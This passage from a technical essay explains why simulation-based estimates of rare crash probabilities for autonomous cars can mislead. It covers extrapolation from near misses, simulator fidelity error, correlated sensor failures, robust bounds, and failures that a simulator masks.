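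The comparison with crash statistics is encouraging but loose. Åsljung's thesis reports that fitting the curve to the same data in two ways led to different conclusions. When he fitted it to only a few of the most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly safer than average. He attributes this to the fact that they were trained test drivers, which is plausible. But crash statistics describe ordinary drivers, and nobody knows the test drivers' true collision rate, so we cannot tell from the comparison which fit was right.

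Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017), in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, found that the choice of performance measure also had a significant effect on the conclusions drawn from field data. The thesis compares measures such as time-to-collision with the *Brake Threat Number*, which is the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the braking the car can achieve. When it exceeds 1, braking can no longer prevent the collision.

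Suppose one car is closing at 8 metres per second on a vehicle 4 metres ahead, and another is closing at 1 metre per second on a vehicle half a metre ahead. Both have a time-to-collision of 0.5 seconds, but the first has to brake at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, and the second at only 1 m/s². A curve fitted to time-to-collision therefore mixes emergencies with gentle manoeuvres in slow traffic. Åsljung found that metrics like the Brake Threat Number, which measure how close the car is to an unavoidable collision, gave more credible estimates.

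He also found that subset simulation was less sensitive to the choice of measure than extrapolation was. He suggests this is likely because subset simulation uses only the order in which the measure ranks the runs, while extrapolation uses the values. For example, replacing time-to-collision with its square root would change the shape of the tail, and therefore the fitted curve, but not the ranking.

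Åsljung's other tests of extrapolation used simulated cut-ins to test an adaptive cruise control that could brake in an emergency. He calculated the Brake Threat Number in two ways. One version predicted, during the run, what would happen if both vehicles kept their current acceleration, and the other used what the vehicles actually did. Using the predictive version instead of the other quadrupled the recorded failure rate. He proposes using extrapolation to monitor cars after release, where a rise in near misses could prompt the manufacturer to withdraw an unsafe system before several collisions have occurred. This seems less demanding than certifying a very small probability in advance, because new data keep arriving and can correct the estimate.

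More recent work has applied the method to larger sets of field data. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) used the Brake Threat Number with field data from Volvo Cars vehicles. They chose the cut-off by optimising several criteria at once, which reduces the reliance on expert judgement, and estimated the mean time between failures with confidence intervals. They present the results as a foundation for deciding whether to deploy a driving system. As in the worked example, the intervals cover uncertainty about the curve's parameters but not about whether the curve itself is right. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes studies by Anis and colleagues that used field data from automated vehicles' own sensors to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los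 Angeles.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested extrapolation from simulated near misses against recorded crashes. The simulated vehicles were ordinary human-driven ones, so the study tests the method and not an autonomous car. They simulated five hours of traffic at each of five signal-controlled junctions in Leeds with each of two driver models. They then applied peaks over threshold to the near misses and compared the predicted crash frequencies with police reports from 2021 to 2023.

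Predictions were consistent with the police records when the near misses came from a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic, but a standard rule-based model allowed no meaningful prediction, presumably because Liu and colleagues had not calibrated the rule-based model to these junctions. The method and the junctions were the same, so the difference came from the simulated drivers, whose behaviour determines the tail that the curve is fitted to.

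Liu and colleagues also counted the crashes that the machine-learning model produced, but this count predicted the real crash frequency poorly. They had expected this, because even the largest driving datasets contain very few crashes for a model to learn from. In this case, the extrapolated value, p_fit, was closer to p_real than p_sim was. Extrapolation can therefore be more accurate than direct counting when a simulator reproduces near misses well but reproduces crashes poorly.

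However, the agreement with police records is a fairly coarse test. If a junction has five crashes in three years, the 95% interval for its annual rate runs from about 0.5 to 3.9, so predictions that differ several-fold can all fall inside it. Crashes at a busy junction are also more common than the failures whose probabilities developers of autonomous cars want to establish.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce the distance developers must drive in road tests. They call extreme value analysis very promising because it needed much less driving in Åsljung's studies than a test based on counting. They found no published criteria for choosing the performance measure, and they consider the main threat to validity to be the assumption that the data meet the theory's mathematical requirements.

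### When near misses and failures have different causes

One of those requirements is that the near misses are independent. Separate simulation runs satisfy this if the computer draws each run's conditions independently. Field records and long traffic simulations usually don't, because one traffic jam can produce dozens of near misses and one near miss lasts for many time steps. Analysts deal with this by *declustering*, or keeping only the worst value from each cluster of related events. Without it, they overstate the precision of the fit. If 1,000 near misses come from 100 traffic jams, the standard error of the shape k may be closer to 0.1 than to 0.03. The worked example shows how much an error of 0.1 in k can change the result.

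Extrapolation also requires the tail to keep the same form from the mildest near misses to failure. Suppose the car in the cut-in example has an emergency brake that acts only when the time-to-collision falls below 1 second. Near misses between 1 and 2 seconds don't show how well the brake works. If it works well, a curve fitted to them overestimates the collision probability. If it sometimes makes the car skid, the curve may underestimate it. Near misses below 1 second would show the change, but the worked example has between 1 and 17 of them in 100,000 runs, too few to fit a separate curve.

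The assumption most likely to cause a large error is that failures have the same mechanism as the near misses. In the worked example, suppose all 1,000 near misses came from the car braking late on a wet road, and the fitted shape is −0.05. The curve matches the data closely and gives a collision probability of 9.5 × 10⁻⁹. But if the car can also have the glare collision described earlier, which has probability 3 × 10⁻⁸, the true p_sim is about four times the estimate.

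The 100,000 runs have only a 0.3% chance of including a glare collision. Glare might also cause near misses, when the camera detects the other vehicle again just in time. Even if these were ten times as common as glare collisions, the chance of seeing one would be about 3%. In nearly every experiment, all the near misses would therefore come from late braking, so checking how well the curve fits them could not reveal the glare mechanism. If glare caused one collision in a million cut-ins, the estimate would be about a hundred times too low, and nine experiments out of ten would still contain no glare collision.

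An engineer who suspects that glare causes failures can use importance sampling to simulate more low-sun scenarios. But a curve fitted to near misses from late braking describes only late braking, and adding more of those near misses doesn't change that.

An analyst who knows about both mechanisms can fit a separate curve to each and add the probabilities. This requires a performance measure that responds to both. Åsljung recommends measures that indicate some threat in every situation that could lead to failure, whatever the cause, and suggests that more than one may be needed. Time-to-collision is a poor measure here because it gives no early warning of a glare collision. A measure of how steadily the camera tracks the other vehicle might give a warning much earlier, although the analyst would still have to work out what value corresponds to a collision. The estimate does not include any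 mechanism that nobody has thought of and that has produced no near misses.

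## Why does a small simulator error change a small probability so much?

Suppose an analyst has avoided the sampling and extrapolation errors described so far and knows that p_sim is 10⁻⁸. Any remaining difference from p_real is fidelity error, which can be large even when the simulator looks accurate. Only one cut-in in 100 million ends in a simulated crash, so an error that is tiny relative to the whole operating distribution can still be much larger than p_sim.

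### What has to match

P_sim denotes the simulator's operating distribution and P₀, as before, the real one. F_sim is the set of conditions in which the simulated car crashes, and F_real the set in which the real car crashes, so

p_sim = P_sim(F_sim) and p_real = P₀(F_real).

The two probabilities are equal if the simulator gets three things right in every condition that belongs to either set:

- the operating distribution, so that these conditions come up as often in the simulator as on the road;
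- the response of the system under test, so that the simulated car brakes, steers and misreads its sensors as the real one would;
- the failure criterion, so that the simulator records a crash exactly when there would be one.

This is the *fidelity assumption*. It is sufficient but not necessary, because errors can cancel. The fidelity error is exactly

p_sim − p_real = [P_sim(F_sim) − P₀(F_sim)] + [P₀(crash only in the simulator) − P₀(crash only in reality)].

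A wrong operating distribution produces the difference in the left-hand brackets, and a wrong response or failure criterion produces the difference in the right-hand brackets. Conditions that are safe both in the simulator and on the road do not appear in the formula. A simulator can therefore reproduce 99.9999% of cut-ins perfectly and still give a p_sim of 10⁻⁸ when p_real is 10⁻⁶.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, argue that simulators can score well on overall statistics and still miss the kinds of collision that kill people. They add that developers usually report total simulated kilometres, which do not show whether the runs covered the dangerous combinations of conditions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) treats everyday driving behaviour and safety-critical events as separate distributions,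 and considers a crash rate unbiased only if both match real data.

For extrapolation, the simulator must also get the frequency and depth of near misses right, because the fitted curve takes its shape from them.

### A slightly wider disturbance

Suppose the car's error in estimating the gap is normally distributed with mean zero. In the simulator the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, and the car crashes if it overestimates the gap by more than 2.81 metres. That is 5.61 standard deviations, so the simulated crash probability, p_sim, is 10⁻⁸. If the real standard deviation is 0.55 metres, the 2.81-metre threshold is only 5.1 standard deviations away, and the real crash probability, p_real, is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. The simulator's standard deviation is five centimetres too small, which makes its estimate of the crash probability 17 times too low.

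The same error does much less damage to a larger probability. The table gives p_real divided by p_sim:

| p_sim | Real standard deviation 5% larger | 10% larger | 20% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 | 7.8 | 37 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 | 17 | 145 |

The normal curve falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), where z is the distance to the limit in standard deviations. A small relative change h in the standard deviation therefore multiplies the probability by roughly e^(hz²), and z² is about 5 at a probability of 10⁻² but 31 at 10⁻⁸. *Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities* (2021) reports the same pattern. When the parameters of its input distributions varied by 10%, the relative uncertainty in the output grew as the event became rarer, which the paper describes as typical of rare-event simulation.

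If the real standard deviation is instead 10% smaller than the simulated one, p_real is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the simulator overstates the crash probability by a factor of 44. The two errors do not cancel. An analyst who thinks the real standard deviation is equally likely to be 10% larger or 10% smaller should expect a crash probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁸, eight times p_sim, because the larger standard deviation contributes nearly all of the average.

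About 200 independent readings are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within 5%, and 5,000 to within 1%. A modest amount of road data would therefore solve the problem if the error were normal. But those readings come from the middle of the distribution, so they don't show whether it is still normal five standard deviations out.

Driving behaviour does not appear to follow a normal distribution. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, with a standard deviation for each prediction. They applied it to recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles from the United States, Europe and China. On average, the actual acceleration differed from the prediction by more than five standard deviations about 71,000 times as often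 as a normal distribution implies.

That factor probably overstates the effect of the tail's shape. It implies that about 4% of the deviations lie beyond five standard deviations, and 4% is the most that Chebyshev's inequality allows any distribution to have that far from its mean. In some datasets the network probably also predicted too small a standard deviation, so the factor seems to reflect errors in both width and shape.

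The effect on simulated crashes was still large. Chen and colleagues simulated 35.3 million miles of traffic with normally distributed driver behaviour and got no crashes, although the real rate of about two per million miles would have produced about 70. When they replaced the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one fitted to the same recordings, the simulation produced 3.1 crashes per million miles. The test statistic they report suggests that this rate is based on only a few crashes, so it shows little more than that the simulated rate has the right order of magnitude.

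### Two sensors with a common cause

Now suppose the car crashes only if its camera and its radar both miss the vehicle that cuts in, and each sensor misses it once in 10,000 cut-ins. If the simulator treats the two failures as independent, its estimate of the crash probability is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. But if a power fault missing from the simulator disables both sensors once in a million cut-ins, p_real is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, about a hundred times the simulated estimate.

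Testing each sensor separately would hardly reveal the power fault, which raises each sensor's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1.01 in 10,000. To measure a rate that precisely, an engineer would have to observe about 10,000 failures, which takes 100 million trials. Testing both sensors together would take fewer trials, but an engineer would still need about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing one joint failure.

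For two sensors with the same failure probability q, the probability that both fail is

q² + ρq(1 − q),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With q = 10⁻⁴, a correlation of only 0.01 has the same effect as the power fault. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured such correlations between neural networks that classified small images, including handwritten characters. Even networks with different designs and separate training data had correlations close to 0.60. At that value the second sensor would be nearly useless, since both would fail in about 6 of every 100,000 cut-ins.

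A camera and a radar have less in common than the networks in that comparison, which were all solving the same toy problem. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional object. This reduced the correlations between the networks' errors more than different training data or designs did, but not enough to justify multiplying the failure probabilities. They also trained the networks until the mean correlation was zero, but the individual networks then made more mistakes.

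Weather and road conditions raise the same problem. Li and colleagues observe that simulators almost always vary physical conditions independently, and give the example of a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility. If each affects 1% of trips, a simulator that draws them independently will produce all three together in one trip in a million. If one kind of storm causes all three, they coincide in up to one trip in a hundred. Assuming independence can also overstate the danger. If glare blinds only the camera and heavy spray blinds only the radar, and glare and spray hardly ever occur together, the real probability of a joint failure may be below 10⁻⁸.

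### Drivers who never brake too hard

Many models of human drivers leave out extreme behaviour by design. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), car-following and lane-changing models cannot generate realistic dangerous events because their designers intended them for crash-free traffic. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) describes one such model that always prevents a collision, sometimes by braking very hard with no reaction time. The study made its simulated driver more realistic by drawing reaction times from a log-normal distribution with a mean of 0.92 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.28 seconds.

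The type of distribution matters more than these two numbers. About 2 reactions in 100,000 take longer than three seconds under the log-normal distribution, compared with about 5 in 100 trillion under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. A fixed reaction time, which *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) lists among the options in use, rules out reactions that slow. *Real-Time Estimation of the Distribution of Brake Response Times* (2014) reports that real reaction times have a long upper tail in virtually every study, and that several studies found a log-normal distribution a good fit.

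A shortened tail does particular damage to extrapolation. In the earlier worked example, contact lay 2 seconds beyond the near-miss cut-off. Suppose the real shape k of the Pareto curve is zero, so that the collision probability is 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. The deepest near misses happen when the other driver cuts in and then brakes hard, but the simulator caps that driver's braking and so leaves them out. The table shows what happens when an analyst with plenty of runs fits the curve to the mean and variance of the remaining near misses:

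| Near misses removed by the cap | Fitted shape k | Estimated collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| deepest 1% | −0.08 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| deepest 5% | −0.2 | 0 |

If the cap removes 1% of near misses, the estimate is more than 6,000 times too low. If it removes 5%, the fitted tail stops about a second short of contact, so the estimate is zero. The zero in the earlier example could have come from too few near misses, but this one comes from the simulator, and more runs would only make the analyst more confident in it.

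A cap can also produce collisions that real drivers would have prevented. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) capped simulated drivers' braking at 4 m/s² in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*. This hides some collisions, because a driver ahead of the tested car can never brake as sharply as real drivers sometimes do. But it creates others, because a driver behind the tested car cannot always brake hard enough to avoid hitting it.

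The effect of a cap depends on how failures happen. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) studies the probability that a sum of many independent random quantities exceeds a high limit. When the quantities have heavy tails, a sum that exceeds the limit usually does so because one quantity is enormous, so cutting off the largest values removes nearly all of the probability. When the tails are light, the sum exceeds the limit because many quantities are each a little larger than usual, and a moderate cut-off changes the probability little. By analogy, a cap on reaction time would matter most if crashes come from a driver who looks away for five seconds, and less if they come from a combination of a slightly short gap, a slightly slippery road and a slightly slow reaction.

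A simulator that only replays recorded values has the same problem, because it can't produce a value more extreme than the largest one recorded. For heavy tails, Huang and colleagues found that this method failed even when the number of records approached 1/p. Confidence intervals from resampling the data were also far too narrow.

### Errors that feed back

The examples so far involve one error at one moment. Because each simulated step feeds into the next, an error can also grow during a run. Suppose the real car's estimate of the gap drifts upwards by b = 1 centimetre at every time step, and the simulator omits this drift. If each step also multiplies the existing drift by a factor a, then

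drift after the next step = a × (drift now) + b.

At ten steps a second, the drift after two seconds is 9 centimetres for a = 0.9, 20 centimetres for a = 1 and 57 centimetres for a = 1.1. Adding each drift to the random gap error in the earlier example multiplies the crash probability of 10⁻⁸ by 2.7, 9 and 400 respectively. A car that keeps correcting its position has a factor a below 1, so feedback can reduce the drift. The factor may exceed 1 in an emergency, for example if the camera's estimate gets worse as the other vehicle fills more of the image. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) includes a proof in which errors compound because a factor of this kind is greater than 1.

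Small errors can also grow in simulated drivers that imitate recordings. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a small deviation from the recorded behaviour leads the imitator into situations that the recordings rarely contain, where it is less accurate and deviates further. If it makes a mistake with probability ε at each of H steps, the expected number of wrong steps is εH if it recovers immediately and about εH²/2 if it never recovers. In a 20-second run with 200 steps, an imitator that never recovers therefore makes about 100 times as many wrong steps.

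Yan and colleagues observed this accumulation in motorway traffic. They took the frequencies of each acceleration and lane change directly from about 8,200 hours of recorded driving, so the simulated drivers were nearly right at every step. After ten minutes of simulated traffic, however, the Hellinger distance between the simulated and recorded speed distributions was 0.79, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Adjusting the simulated drivers to match the recorded long-run speeds reduced the distance to 0.15.

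They then tested the same automated car among these adjusted drivers and in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, with a standard driver model calibrated to recorded driving. In five million runs of 400 metres, the car had 276 accidents among the adjusted drivers and none in SUMO. By the 3/n rule, its accident probability in SUMO was at least 90 times lower. Sampling error cannot explain this gap, but Yan and colleagues did not compare either rate with real accidents, so the test does not show that the rate among the adjusted drivers is accurate.

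### Why a good overall match is weak evidence

Developers often judge a simulator by a single distance between simulated and real distributions. The *total-variation distance*, d, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Even if the simulated car responds perfectly, all that d guarantees is

p_real ≤ p_sim + d.

A distance d of 0.01 would be an excellent match for most purposes, but the real crash probability could still be as high as 1%. Showing that p_real is at most twice a p_sim of 10⁻⁸ would require d to be 10⁻⁸ or less. Without further assumptions, measuring d that accurately would take at least as much real driving as counting the crashes.

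Other general distances are similarly insensitive to the tail. Chen and colleagues also compared their two models of driver behaviour by *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. Replacing the normal distribution reduced the divergence only from 0.42 to 0.20, but in the tail beyond five standard deviations the average error fell from a factor of about 71,000 to about 12%.

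A comparison limited to crashes avoids this dilution but may not measure how often crashes happen. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses total variation and a measure related to KL divergence to compare the mix of crash types in generated scenarios with the real mix. A simulator could match the real mix exactly and still produce every type of crash a hundred times too rarely.

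### The worst case within a set distance

When a model is only approximately right, an analyst can report a worst case instead of a single estimate. *Distributionally robust* estimation considers every distribution within a chosen distance of the fitted one and takes the highest failure probability among them. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) applied this to 48 years of rainfall records from south-west England. Under the fitted distribution, the daily rainfall exceeded once in 100 years was 98.6 millimetres. In the worst case, it was about 132 millimetres.

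For a crash probability of 10⁻⁸, the worst case can be too high to be useful. With KL divergence, the worst alternative multiplies the probability of every crash by the same factor θ and slightly reduces the probability of everything else. For an allowed distance δ, θ solves

pθ ln θ + (1 − pθ) ln[(1 − pθ)/(1 − p)] = δ.

With p = 10⁻⁸ and δ = 0.1, the worst-case probability pθ is about 0.8%. To guarantee a probability below 10⁻⁷, δ could be at most about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the analyst again needs an almost perfect match.

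Blanchet and Murthy prove that a KL neighbourhood, however small, contains distributions with unrealistically heavy tails, so they also consider Rényi divergences. This family has a parameter α and includes KL divergence at α = 1. Larger values of α more heavily penalise distributions that make rare events much more common. With the same δ of 0.1, the worst-case probability falls to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ at α = 2 and 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ at α = 5. The analyst chooses α, and raising it from 1 to 5 lowers the bound by a factor of more than 20,000.

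Blanchet and Murthy choose α from the uncertainty in the fitted shape, or from expert knowledge, and estimate δ from the data. This is reasonable for rainfall, where the records cover half the period in question. A new car's records contain few or no crashes, so they provide little evidence of how far the simulator is from reality in the situations that lead to crashes.

In *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation*, Bai, Lam and Zhang (2023) calculate the worst tail consistent with the data, without choosing a distance. They assume only that the probability density keeps falling beyond a cut-off, or that it falls ever more slowly. In their tests, the resulting bounds were correct more often than those from extreme value theory, but wider.

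Robust estimates based on KL or Rényi divergence also can't account for events that the original distribution rules out, because both divergences are infinite if the alternative gives such events any probability. Blanchet and Murthy show that when the fitted tail stops at some point, no distribution within a finite distance extends past it. With the capped drivers, the fitted tail ended a second short of contact, so the worst-case collision probability is also zero, whatever finite distance the analyst allows. A total-variation neighbourhood does include distributions with the lost collisions, but an allowed distance of 1% gives a worst-case collision probability of 1%.

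## Why can a missing event not be told apart from a masked one?

If a simulator rules a collision out, its record gives no sign that anything has been lost. Suppose a billion simulated cut-ins contain no collision caused by glare. There are three possible explanations:

- The glare collision is a *missing event*. It does not happen on real roads either, or so rarely that it makes no difference to the claim.
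- The glare collision is a *masked event*. It can happen on real roads, but the simulator keeps it out of the record.
- The glare collision is an undiscovered event, which the simulator can produce but has not produced so far.

More runs will eventually reveal an undiscovered event, but not a masked one. After enough clean runs, the analyst can dismiss the idea that the event is undiscovered, but still can't tell whether it is missing or masked.

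These terms are not standard, and other authors use "unknown unknowns" in two different senses. *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators* (Wehbe and Bak, 2025) uses it for rare behaviours that a simulator can produce but nobody has looked for, which are undiscovered events. The paper's search method skips inputs that lie between inputs already known to behave alike. In a benchmark where an object moves across a grid, it found an average of more than 136 different routes in 5,000 simulations, while random sampling found fewer than half as many in 100,000. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) uses the phrase for phenomena that the model leaves out because the modeller has not recognised them. A failure caused by such a phenomenon is a masked event, and a faster search of the simulator cannot find it.

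### How a simulator hides a failure

The simplest cause is that the simulator leaves out a mechanism. For example, a camera simulated without glare works as well at sunset as at noon. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), a review of research on unusual driving situations, finds that simulators often fail to reproduce sensor noise and variable weather, either of which can make a real car fail to detect another vehicle.

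A simulator can also include a mechanism but cancel some of its effects with an idealised component. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models how perception failures affect the probability of an accident. It assumes that the car detects every hazard after a short delay, and that no accident can happen during the delay. Perception failures still raise the accident probability in this model, but the car can never hit a cyclist it has not noticed. Simulated drivers who always brake in time have a similar effect, because they make up for the tested car's mistakes.

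An unrealistic failure early in a run can hide a realistic one later. *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that programs that search for failures in driving simulators typically stop a round of testing at the first violation. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which simulated vehicles cut across the tested car so suddenly that it cannot avoid a collision. If this happens 50 metres before a pedestrian crossing and the run ends, the testers don't learn whether the car would have stopped for the pedestrian. The same problem arose in the Boeing airliner study, where exaggerated turbulence would usually have caused a loss of control before the kind of crash under study could occur.

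Sometimes a failure happens in the simulator, but the software does not register it. Fu and colleagues examined CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. In one run, the corner of a car struck the rear wheel of a bicycle and knocked it over, but CARLA's collision detector reported nothing. It did report the collision in an almost identical run. In 36 hours, their search program found 473 unreported collisions of ten types, including one type in which the car hit a bicycle from behind and sent it flying. CARLA's developers confirmed all of them and soon fixed some. The program searched by altering known collisions, so the count does not measure what share of ordinary crashes CARLA misses.

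A long time step can cause similar errors. Suppose a drone half a metre long flies at 20 metres per second towards a thin cable, and the simulator checks for contact every 0.05 seconds. The drone moves a metre between checks but overlaps the cable for only about half a metre, so about half of these collisions fall between checks. In those cases the drone appears to pass through the cable unharmed, unless the simulator also calculates contact between steps.

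A simulator that generates its scenes with a neural network may also fail to produce the conditions that the tester requested. *WM-Cov* (2026) describes a tester who asks for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and gets a daytime scene with only vehicles. If the log lists that run under the requested conditions, it can look like evidence that the car is safe around pedestrians on rainy nights, even though the run didn't test that. *WM-Cov* therefore proposes recording the requested and actual conditions separately.

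### Two worlds with the same record

When the simulator omits a mechanism, its output cannot show whether that mechanism causes real failures. Two worlds could agree on everything the simulator represents, including the road, the traffic and the car's software, and differ only in the coating on the car's camera lens, which the simulator leaves out. In world A, the coating suppresses low sunlight and the car never has a glare collision. In world B, the coating scatters the light, the camera loses the vehicle ahead, and the car has a glare collision with probability q per cut-in.

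Let Y be the complete output of n simulated runs. Y depends on the simulator's code, its operating distribution, the driving software and the random numbers drawn. All of these are the same in both worlds, so every possible output is equally probable in A and B:

P(Y | A) / P(Y | B) = 1.

This ratio is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds of A against B are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. Because the ratio is 1 here, the odds stay the same, and an analyst who gives world B a 5% chance before the simulation should still give it 5% after a billion clean runs.

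If the simulator does model the lens coating, the glare collision is at worst undiscovered, and clean runs count against it. A clean record then has probability (1 − q)ⁿ in world B and probability 1 in world A, leaving other kinds of failure aside. For q = 10⁻⁶ and the same 5% prior, the analyst's belief in world B changes as follows:

| Clean runs | Simulator models the coating | Simulator omits it |
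|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 million | 1.9% | 5% |
| 3 million | 0.26% | 5% |
| 10 million | 0.0002% | 5% |
| 1 billion | practically 0 | 5% |

The remaining 5% is large compared with the probabilities engineers want to establish. Suppose the simulator, which omits glare, gives a p_sim of 10⁻⁸ from other causes. A 5% chance that glare adds 10⁻⁶ to the real failure probability raises its expected value by 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is five times p_sim.

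The argument applies to near misses and fitted curves as well as to counts of failures, because all of them are calculated from Y. Importance sampling changes which runs the simulator performs, but each new run still has the same probability in both worlds. Any statistical test of the output therefore raises an alarm equally often in worlds A and B.

The developers' decision to leave out glare could be good evidence that it doesn't matter, especially if they drove thousands of kilometres at sunset before deciding. But the analyst should already have used this evidence about how the simulator was built when choosing the 5%, and running the finished simulator adds nothing to it.

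In practice the analyst may not know whether the simulator represents glare well enough to produce the collision. Suppose the chance that it doesn't is 20%, whichever world is the real one. A billion clean runs then practically rule out a glare collision that the simulator could have produced, but they leave the masked one untouched. The belief in world B falls to

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%.

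However many runs the analyst adds, they reduce the odds of world B by at most a factor of five. This limit comes entirely from the 20% doubt about the simulator.

Another defense of a clean record is that the simulated conditions were harsher than real ones. Like Deep-PrAE, this argument assumes that a car that passes a hard test will also pass easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested eight openly available driving systems and report that most lacked this consistency. Even a consistent car would give little reassurance here, because a short gap tests the brakes and glare tests the camera, and neither is a milder form of the other.

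### When only the first failure is visible

Medical statisticians have a similar problem, called *competing risks*. An animal in an experiment may die of either of two diseases, and the experimenter then can't see when the other would have killed it. Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, gives each animal a potential survival time for each disease, the age at which it would die if that disease were the only risk. The experimenter observes only the shorter time and the cause of death. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, describe the same problem for a machine with two ways of failing.

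Tsiatis proved that these observations do not determine how long animals would live if one of the diseases disappeared. A model with independent survival times can always reproduce the data exactly, and so can infinitely many models with dependent times. A close fit from an independent model is therefore not evidence that the times are independent, although Tsiatis notes that researchers often expressed satisfaction when they found one.

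In his example, the probability that the first survival time exceeds t₁ and the second exceeds t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − δt₁t₂),

where δ determines how the two times are related. If the first disease were the only risk, the probability of surviving to age 10 would be e⁻¹, or 37%. With δ = 0.02, an analyst who assumes independence gets e⁻², or 14%. More animals would only make the 14% more precise.

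The same problem arises when simulated runs end early. Suppose another vehicle rams the car and ends the run in one run in a million, and the car never hits a pedestrian in any run. If ramming has nothing to do with pedestrians, the 999,999 runs that continue are a fair sample, and pedestrian collisions are very rare. But ramming might occur mostly at crowded crossings, where the car would also have hit someone. In the extreme case, every run that ended early would otherwise have ended in a pedestrian collision. The probability of a pedestrian collision without the ramming could therefore be anywhere between 0 and 10⁻⁶.

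Bedford and Meilijson attribute bounds of this kind to Peterson. The bounds are *sharp*, meaning the data alone cannot narrow them. A trillion runs would measure the rate of ramming very precisely, but the upper bound on pedestrian collisions would still be 10⁻⁶, a hundred times a target of 10⁻⁸.

The usual statistical treatment of the competing event does not remove the difficulty. Analysts can treat a death from the first disease as if the animal had left the study. This correctly gives the rate of the second disease among animals still alive, but *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* explains that it does not show what would happen if the first disease did not exist.

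Recording other variables that influence survival, such as how crowded each crossing was in the driving example, can sometimes separate the risks. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which this works for two common families of statistical model. Both risks must operate in the recorded data, so the method cannot help with a mechanism that the simulator omits. The effect of an omitted mechanism is also harder to bound, because glare could affect every run in the record, whereas ramming can hide events only in runs that ended early.

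### Checks that can expose a mask

The two-worlds argument applies only to the output of a fixed simulator. Engineers can expose certain masks by examining the simulator, changing it or comparing it with something else.

The full log of a run can reveal a failure that the software did not register. Fu and colleagues calculated whether the box around the car overlapped the box around the other road user, and compared the result with CARLA's own report. An overlap without a report indicated an unregistered collision. This works because the log records positions even when it records no collision. If the log stores positions only at each time step, however, it will show no overlap when a drone passes through a cable between two steps. Running the simulation again with a shorter step would expose the collision.

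Engineers can easily find runs that ended early and repeat them with the same random numbers but without whatever ended them, such as a vehicle that rammed the car. Experimenters cannot do this with animals, because they cannot revive a dead animal and remove the disease that killed it. A billion runs would contain about 1,000 rammings. If engineers repeat all of them without the ramming vehicle and no pedestrian is hit, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of rammings that masked a pedestrian collision. The upper bound on the probability that a run contains a pedestrian collision masked by ramming then falls from 10⁻⁶ to about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

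That bound applies to the simulator. Removing the first failure is also not always so simple. Engineers could prevent the airliner from going out of control in exaggerated turbulence, but they would then be simulating an unrealistically stable aircraft.

Inspecting the model can uncover idealised components and omissions. For example, the description of the junction model includes the assumption that the car cannot hit a hazard it has overlooked. This shows that the simulator could not have produced such an accident, so the accident's absence from the record is not evidence of safety, but it does not show whether the accident happens on real roads. Inspectors also find only the omissions they think to look for. Lens coatings, for instance, do not appear in a list of what a simulator contains if nobody considered them.

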